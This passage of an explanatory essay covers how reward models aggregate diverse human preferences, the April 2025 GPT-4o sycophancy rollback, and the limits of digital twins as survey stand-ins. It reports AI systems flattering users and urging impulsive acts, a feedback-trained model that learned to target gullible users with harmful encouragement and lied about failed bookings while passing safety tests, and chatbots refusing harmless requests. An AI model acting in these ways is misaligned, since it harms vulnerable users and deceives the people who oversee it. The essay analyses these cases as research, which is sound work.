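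Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study users who each follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with a personal utility, or value, for every response. They find that standard training discounts users with strong preferences. If the differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted preferences are a weighted average of individual ones, and each user's weight depends on the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve:

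weight = p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the user picks the response they like better. With a utility gap of 4 between two responses, p is 98.2% and the weight is about 0.018. With a gap of 0.5, p is 62.2% and the weight is 0.235, which is 13 times as large. A user's overall weight is the average of these weights across all the pairs they might see.

The users who care most still influence the result, although Aouad and colleagues also claim that, in the limit, these users are ignored. The weight multiplies each user's preferences, which are larger for users who care more, and under the paper's own assumptions the product levels off instead of falling to zero. Someone who cares enormously still votes for their favourite every time, but the comparisons can't show how much more they care than someone with a moderately strong preference.

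In the paper's example, 70% of users mildly prefer a response, with a utility gap of 1, and 30% oppose it. If the opponents' gap is 3, the response wins 53% of comparisons even though its average utility is −0.2. If their gap is 100, it still wins 51%, with an average utility of −29.3.

Their proposed remedy, the Sign Estimator, replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts only whether the rater chose the higher-scoring response, and so ignores the size of the majority. It recovers the average user's ranking if preferences are symmetric, meaning that departures of any given size are equally common above and below the average. The researchers tested it on 200 digital twins, each a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The twins judged 43,834 pairs of responses. The Sign Estimator reduced disagreement with the twins' average preferences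 from 12% of pairs under standard training to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each.

Those results come from simulated raters. The method also wouldn't help with the two groups above, since the response that 70% mildly prefer still wins 51% of comparisons. One group there cares much more than the other, as with the Pell Grant, and a reward model that doesn't capture the strength of preferences does the most damage in such cases.

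### What an accuracy score leaves out

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response a rater chose. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, even a perfect pooled model matches only 60% of their choices. This accuracy figure doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority from one pair to the next.

Suppose the test contains 50 such pairs. If the same people are in the minority on every pair, the model predicts every choice correctly for 60% of users and no choices correctly for the rest. If different people are in the minority on each pair, the model is right about 60% of the time for every user. The same is true if all users share a taste but accidentally pick the response they like less 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the model fails a fixed group of people only in the first.

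*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a gap with a small simulation of 60 artificial raters, 20 each who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model agreed with one group 56% of the time and with the other two about 41% of the time. When the researchers sorted the raters into clusters and trained a reward model for each, agreement rose to between 64% and 73%.

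The paper attributes the gap to a majority dominating the data, but the three groups were the same size. The pooled model was also a weak baseline, since its overall accuracy was 47%, worse than tossing a coin. A quarter of the raters were held out for testing, so each group's figure is based on only about 80 comparisons. The simulation shows that an overall score can hide large differences between groups, but it doesn't show how large those differences are among real users.

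### How much real raters disagree

People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if everyone had a stable favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same favourite would then also agree only 68% of the time, so much of the disagreement between raters could be noise.

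Developers can't fix this just by removing a few careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently raters judged similar cases in a dataset about harmful content. Most were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones.

Pooling reduces this kind of noise well. If people share a favourite and each picks it 80% of the time, a majority of eleven raters will pick it 99% of the time. A pooled reward model therefore works best on questions where people want the same thing, such as the correct answer to a sum.

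Comparing types of rater requires the same caution. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed on half of them. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

Noise could account for this apparent difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four raters had the same favourite and each picked it 80% of the time, with no ties, the two pairs would choose opposite winners in about 11% of the cases where each pair was unanimous. This check is rough, because the 80% comes from a different task and only ten people, but it shows that the 9.2% can't establish a difference in taste by itself.

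Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. But those models were fairly far apart, and the two groups would be less likely to agree on the order of closer ones. Jha estimates that switching between the two types of rater would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. The choice of rater affects a reward model even more, because it learns from the individual comparisons and not from the final ranking.

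The PRISM dataset has more information about its raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, giving them average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

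In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more often than not. Some of those choices would have changed with a different prompt or on a different day, so we can't conclude that 55% of people had a lasting preference for another model.

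Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group picks the model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average results tended to be better than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. This is evidence that some groups can lose systematically, but the test was about choosing between whole models and didn't follow individuals from one comparison to the next.

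Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers wrote many of the responses to reflect either traditional or secular values, or to emphasise either security or self-expression. Within every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. In English, nearly all of the 21 leading language models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell in that region. Each person's scores are based on about 14 choices across the two dimensions, so part of the variation is noise, but noise can't explain why the models are so far to one side.

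That one-sidedness limits what a reward model can learn, because raters can't choose a response they aren't offered. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from the same model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasised security. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four responses representing "diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Systems trained on these more varied responses also learned to express a chosen set of values much better. An AI model judged which responses fitted those values, so this part of the study tested what systems can learn from training, not whether users were happier.

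The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, using more varied responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. Calculating a pooled model's accuracy separately for each rater would test whether it consistently fails the same people. If every rater had a 60% chance of agreeing with the model on each comparison, accuracy among raters with 67 comparisons would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points by chance alone. A much wider spread would show that the model is less accurate for some raters than others. The test would also need repeated judgements to distinguish raters with different preferences from careless ones, who would disagree with any model.

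Some evidence suggests that reward models are less reliable when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between reward-model scores and average human ratings was 0.33 overall. It fell to about zero for some sets of disputed responses under one measure of disagreement, but stayed above 0.3 throughout under another.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

A reward model can report how divided people are without knowing who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every response, and the chance that a beats b is

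Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large s.

They tested the idea on data from raters, some instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which instruction each rater had followed. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, so the method had detected that information was missing.

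The researchers then made the reward model more cautious by judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its mean, so that a response with a high mean but strong opposition would score poorly. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
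|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of possible scores, judged by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of possible scores, judged by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since both new models did worse than the standard one when judged by their means. Caution suits jailbreaks, where refusing is usually right. On a question of taste, it would favour responses that nobody dislikes, and it wouldn't identify which kind of user is asking.

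Getting more information from each rater would help. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. But developers can repeat the test, unlike a court assessing an offender's risk. Indifferent raters will often switch, while those with strong preferences will repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for having each rater compare three responses instead of two.

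Developers who know how preferences vary among users must still decide how to weigh them. Suppose one answer is worth 10 points to 60% of users and 4 to the rest, while another is worth 5 to everyone. The first has the higher average, 7.6 against 5. A worst-group objective, which makes the least satisfied group as well off as possible, selects the second, so the smaller group gains one point and the larger group loses five. This objective protects minorities from neglect, but it can impose large losses on most people for a small gain, and the result depends on how developers define the groups.

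*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) takes the less demanding approach of seeking Pareto-optimal systems, in which no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. This rules out needless harm, but both answers in the example are Pareto-optimal, so somebody still has to choose between them.

### Learning one user's preferences

A system that can give different people different answers may not need to choose between their preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained to infer a user's type from their choices and score responses accordingly. The system can start from the population's preferences and adjust as the user makes choices.

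A few choices can be enough to identify a user's type if there are only a few types. In the A, B and C example, a new user has a 40% chance of belonging to the group that prefers B to A. Suppose everyone picks the option they prefer 80% of the time. If the user picks B over A once, the chance rises to 73%, and a second choice like this on a similar pair raises it to 91%. The first choice is weak evidence, though, because a fifth of the larger group would also have picked B by accident. Real users don't fall neatly into two types, so learning their preferences takes more data.

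Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that adapts to a new user without retraining, using the user's choices as examples. They prove that it can remain wrong about some users however many choices it is given, and that adding the time each choice took can correct this, since fast choices tend to signal strong preferences. They conclude that adapting to a new person from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but the proof covers only a simple one-layer model that decodes every user's choices by the same linear rule. If a user follows the Bradley-Terry model, enough repeated choices reveal the score gaps, because a response that wins 73% of the time must score 1 point higher. Response times may still be useful in practice, since few users would answer the same question dozens of times.

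### Should everyone get the same system?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a system trained to be direct fails the 40% on every question. Those raters may also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. Gârbacea also cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones. The argument is strong for matters of style, because giving one person a shorter answer has almost no effect on other users.

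The most serious objection is that a system trained to satisfy one person may learn to flatter them. Suppose 5% of raters hold some false belief and like to hear it confirmed. In pooled data, the other 95% outvote them. A reward model fitted to just one of those believers will score agreement with the belief highly. The danger is greater if the model is trained on a live user's approval instead of a considered comparison. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people's preferences can conflict with their interests, as when users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

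Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation, filter bubbles and users becoming locked into their current values, but replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This reply is weak because a shared system, even if it suits some people badly, doesn't hold a detailed record of which arguments and emotional appeals work on each of them. Gârbacea's evidence that pooled systems also cause epistemic harm is more persuasive. It includes a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

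Another objection is that some norms should be collective. If a user asks for help with something that could injure a third party, a reward model fitted to that user would leave out the preferences of everyone else affected. Pooling is right in principle here, but hired raters are not an electorate, and nobody voted on using Borda count or on which responses the raters would compare. Gârbacea suggests setting collective limits through open deliberation and giving people ways to contest them.

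The resulting proposal, "bounded personalization", would have systems adapt their tone, length and level of expertise to the user, but keep factual accuracy, safety information and protections for third parties the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, it would allow personalisation only under safeguards such as user control and exposure to other views. These limits are hard to apply because style and substance overlap. A user who always prefers short answers may be glad to lose the caveats from a film review, but a system that learns to drop caveats could also leave out a warning about mixing two medicines.

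## Chatbots tuned to average user approval

The raters who train a reward model usually judge answers to other people's questions. Once a chatbot is public, its developer can also learn from the users who asked the questions, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect and comes from the people who will act on the advice. In April 2025 OpenAI added it to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated version within days.

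### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, brought in fresher data and changed how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

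Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one. Such tests track overall figures for thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the evaluation and A/B results were favorable.

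The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good, and to test for sycophancy before release. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

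Two separate mistakes could explain why the trial misled OpenAI. One is relying on thumbs-up ratings, which record how an answer feels at the time, even though advice that feels good can turn out badly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This mistake would have caused trouble even if all users were identical. The other is aggregation error, because a good average doesn't show which users were worse off. OpenAI conceded in the same statement that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the size of the trial or a breakdown of its results, so we can't tell how much each mistake contributed.

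### What a rise from 50% to 60% can hide

In a hypothetical A/B test, 50% of users approve of the old model's answer and 60% approve of the new model's. Different people rate each model, so the trial doesn't record anyone's reaction to both. In principle, though, every user belongs to one of four groups: those who would approve of both answers, only the old one, only the new one, or neither.

| | Would approve of the new answer | Would not | Total |
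|---|---|---|---|
| Would approve of the old answer | Still satisfied | Lose out | 50% |
| Would not | Gain | Still dissatisfied | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Like Robinson's census percentages, the trial gives the table's totals but not its cells. The users who lose out are those who liked the old answer (the top row, 50%) but would not like the new one (the "would not" column, 40%), so they can't exceed 40%. They could also number zero, if everyone who liked the old answer likes the new one too and another 10% join them. If 40% lose out, 50% gain. The trial measures only the difference between the two groups, and in every case the gainers outnumber the losers by 10 points.

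If p is approval of the old model, q is approval of the new one and L is the share who lose out, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ L ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

A bigger trial estimates p and q more precisely, but the range for L stays just as wide.

Narrowing the range for L, the share of users who lost out, takes a different kind of data. Traits that predict approval can lower the upper limit. Suppose approval rises from 90% to 95% among the half of users who are easily pleased, and from 10% to 25% among the half who are hard to please. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%, but at most 5% of the first half and 10% of the second can have lost out, so L is at most 7.5%. Traits that separate users into a group whose approval rose and a group whose approval fell raise the lower limit. If approval rises from 45% to 65% among four fifths of users and falls from 70% to 40% among the rest, the averages are again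 50% and 60%, but at least 30% of the smaller group, or 6% of all users, must have lost out.

The most direct way to check whether a new model serves some users worse than the old one is to show the same person an answer from each. A chatbot's developer can do this easily, but ratings are noisy. Users who approved of answers at random, half the time, would approve of the old model's answer but not the new one's in 25% of pairs, even if the two models were identical. The developer would therefore also need ratings of pairs in which both answers come from the old model, to see how often people's ratings differ when the model is the same.

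None of this would identify users who approve of advice that harms them. To identify them, the developer would have to find out later how the advice turned out.

### Training that singled out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a chatbot whose most harmful answers won approval. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that another language model produced for simulated users.

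In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

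The model could treat this small group differently from the other 98% because the conversation revealed which kind of user was present. Encouraging the gullible users did not lower the model's approval from anyone else, so training could reward it however few of them there were. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, since the model generally has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

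Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training was gameable, and when only 2% were, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. The test prompts probably lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. Even a test on typical conversations would have shown little of it, because a model that harmed every user in the gameable 2% and nobody else would still behave well in 98% of cases.

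The remedies had similar problems. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice. It did improve the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in a booking setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

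The simulated feedback was designed to reward harm, so the experiment shows that such training can produce harmful behaviour but doesn't measure how often feedback from real users would do so. The models tested are also old, although similar harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later audits of commercial chatbots have found that behaviour varies with the user's vulnerability, but they have not shown that user feedback is the cause. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting a belief validated. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour was most severe when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. It was significantly less severe in control conversations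 with healthy users who had the same aims.

Much of the risk came from ordinary supportiveness. Enthusiasm about a bold plan is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone in a manic episode. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) likewise attributes most of the harm it found to caring responses that mirrored the user's feelings.

Newer models in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues generally did better than older ones from the same developer, with xAI's Grok as the exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well with every type of user. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

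### Turning rates into people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to a timeline in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* by the Korean journalist 문 (2026). By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to an OpenAI executive in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

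| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only an extrapolation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an account of later safety work, calls such cases uncommon but gives no new rates. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs. The total for October 2025 could therefore range from 1.2 million, with maximum overlap, to 2.96 million, with none.

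These figures count signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway, and some were not in crisis. For example, if one user in 1,000 were in crisis, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would be wrong about more than half the people it flagged. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

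An ordinary A/B test has almost no chance of detecting harm to groups this small. With 10,000 users on each model, about 15 on the new one would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If all 15 gave a thumbs-down where they would have given the old model a thumbs-up, average approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.7 points between two groups of that size. If the new model pleased those users while harming them, average approval would rise.

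Random samples of messages have the same problem. OpenAI estimated that one in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it also tests models on collections of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On those about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The standards leave room for judgement, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

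### The same answer for different people

Difficult conversations are a poor test of ordinary advice that is dangerous only for some readers. A healthy adult can usually fast for a day without trouble, but someone with an eating disorder may not be able to. Scoring the advice once, without specifying a user, doesn't measure this difference.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers for different people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for fictional people with low, medium or high vulnerability, whom professionals had created. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people.

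A second experiment tested whether users could avoid this by explaining their circumstances. The questions included up to five facts about the person asking. Scores for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, but were still about a point below the scores for a generic user.

The researchers didn't check these ratings against those of human experts, and a model that reads about someone's debts and illnesses might give any answer a lower score. But scores for people with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose, so adding a profile doesn't by itself lower the rating. A better check would be to score each answer against the profile of a different, equally vulnerable person. If the score fell just as far, the model would be reacting to vulnerability in general rather than to a mismatch between the advice and the person.

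For *How SafIs ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A model scored the answers twice, once in isolation and once with a profile built from what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. It rated about 22% of the conversations high-risk in isolation, and adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country.

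That increase is a net figure, like the 10-point rise in the invented trial. About one in four conversations that seemed safe in isolation were unsafe for the person asking. These made up nearly 20% of all conversations, so roughly 3% to 6% must have moved from high-risk to safe for the net rise to be only 13 to 17 points. The profiles also changed which topics looked dangerous. Fitness conversations were among the safest in isolation and among the riskiest once the model had information about users' medical conditions.

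The donors were not a representative sample, and no clinician scored the answers. One author read 128 of the conversations rated high-risk and found a specific fault in every one, but that check covered only scores given in isolation. The paper reports that risk rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, whereas the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues found progress. The two results are compatible because real users chose what to ask and may have brought harder questions to newer models, while the audit tested every chatbot with the same simulated users.

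### What averages catch and what tailoring costs

A/B tests are still valuable. They measure the reactions of real users, and random assignment means that any large difference in approval probably comes from the model. They can catch problems that annoy many people, such as wrong answers or needless refusals. Expert testers are few, and their tastes may not match those of users, so a company that always followed the testers' hunches would sometimes hold back real improvements.

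The April fault affected more than a minority of users. OpenAI describes the model as noticeably more sycophantic in general, so an average score on a suitable test would probably have exposed the fault before release. In that case, OpenAI needed a better measure to average at least as much as it needed a breakdown by user.

An average is less useful when an answer suits most people but endangers a few. Chatbots could adapt their answers to each user's vulnerability, but this can still mean applying a group's average to an individual, only with a smaller group. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 157 user profiles, each including a detail such as a medical condition or a criminal record. They made 1,507 requests that they considered dangerous for the user described, and counted a refusal as the correct response. On average, the models refused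 only 18.6% of the requests.

Some of those refusals would be hard to justify, such as refusing to tell a person with an arson conviction how to start a fire quickly, or refusing to help someone with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. Most people with an old arson conviction who ask about fires may be going camping. Refusing them all is another aggregation error. A chatbot could score 100% for safety by refusing everything, so In and colleagues also measured helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, 63.8%, but fulfilled only 69.5% of harmless requests, compared with an average of 81.6%.

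Tailoring also requires information that people may not want a company to keep. The profiles in the health study covered users' mental state, family situation and finances. OpenAI described a narrower approach in May 2026, called "safety summaries". These are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

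OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but it is another average, so it can't show whether the few users with a mistaken summary got worse answers. The summaries' average score for factual accuracy was 4.34 out of 5. Detection can also involve human readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads users' messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

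The cues that would let a system recognise and protect vulnerable users also let the model in the 2024 experiment exploit them. Whether a system learns to protect or exploit these users depends on what its developer rewards, and rewarding average approval can teach it to exploit them.

Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks by testing answers against hypothetical user profiles instead of profiling real users. If a test shows that an answer about fasting is dangerous for people with diabetes, the developer can train the chatbot to mention diabetes to everyone who asks. Other users spend a few seconds reading the warning, and nobody has to disclose a diagnosis. The chatbot can also ask a question before it answers. Neither method is much use for someone in a manic episode, who may not recognise it and may ignore a warning. Protecting that person probably means checking what users write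 for signs of mania, with some false alarms and some loss of privacy for everyone else.

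## Language models that imitate survey respondents

Developers who test a chatbot on hypothetical users usually have another language model play those users. Social scientists and market researchers similarly have models answer surveys, because a model responds in seconds and costs far less than recruiting people. In the simplest version, they give the model a short description, such as "a conservative white man of 50", and ask how he would answer. A digital twin is a more ambitious version that imitates one particular person.

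### How a digital twin works

Researchers usually build and test a digital twin in four steps:

1. They collect a large amount of information from the person, through a long questionnaire or an interview.
2. They put all of it into the model's prompt.
3. They add a new question and instruct the model to answer it as this person would.
4. They ask the real person the same question and compare the two answers.

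Some users of twins need only a population's distribution of answers. A pollster estimating what share of voters supports a tax can tolerate mistakes about individuals if the mistakes cancel out. Other users need a particular person's answer, for example when a twin negotiates for its owner.

Predicting each person's answer can conflict with reproducing the population's overall split. Suppose everyone in a population has a 60% chance of answering yes to a question, and the model can't tell people apart. If it answers yes for everyone, it is right for 60% of them, but the simulated poll shows 100% support. If it answers yes for a random 60% of people, the poll is correct, but the model is right for only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²).

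### Nineteen studies with 164 outcomes

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, tested twins on both aims in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 did. The researchers had preregistered the studies, publishing in advance their plans to measure 164 outcomes. Each participant's twin, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

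They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's length. The third column of the table converts this into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error, 1-to-7 scale | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.197 |
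| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.6 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 2.2 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 comes from a generous measure. Someone who answers 4 to every question on a 1-to-7 scale is never more than 3 points out, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.5. A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine tenths of the full twin's improvement over random answers. The difference in accuracy between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was small enough to be chance.

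The personal data improved the correlation more than the accuracy. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain how it can rise without a gain in accuracy. For example, two people with the same demographic profile might rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

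Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. If answers followed a bell curve, ranking two randomly chosen people by their twins' answers would put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The twins' average answer also differed from the human average, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the human average roughly as well as the twins did.

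Some of these errors arise because the twins make the sensible choice more often than people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins built from the same public dataset a vaccination scenario in which roughly 45% of people typically refuse. Across five models, the twins' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A health agency that relied on them would badly underestimate resistance.

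The twins were also too much alike, with answers that varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the real people. The test of the Sign Estimator for reward models used 200 digital twins as raters, so their preferences may also have been more uniform than those of real users.

The model is not the only reason for the weak correlations. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction method, XGBoost, on the same personal data plus up to 650 real people's answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29, so either the 500 answers contain limited information about these outcomes or they contain more than either method can extract. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, yet their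 correlation was about the same as XGBoost's when it was trained on 180 people's answers. That is an achievement, but the twins still don't copy individuals accurately. None of the other models tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the twins' correlation above 0.232.

### Why an earlier study reported much better figures

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had seemed to show that twins could capture individuals well. They built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and asked the twins questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted result that twins are 85% as accurate as the people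 themselves. For personality traits, the correlation between twin and person was 0.78.

Correlations like that one are not comparable with the mega-study's 0.20. Park and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across several questions or traits, then averaged over people. Peng and colleagues calculated one for each question across people, then averaged over questions. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and their twins' answers are in brackets.

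| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family matters to me | 7 (6) | 5 (6) | 6 (7) | 0 |
| I enjoy cooking | 3 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 (4) | 0 |
| I trust advertising | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 1 (2) | 0 |
| **Correlation across statements** | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | |

Every twin looks like a close match down the columns, but comparing people along the rows shows that the twins are useless for identifying who values family most or who trusts advertising least. The correlations are high because the twins reflect that most people care more about family than about advertising, which requires no information about Ana, Ben or Carla. If Ana were compared with Ben's twin, the correlation would still be 0.82.

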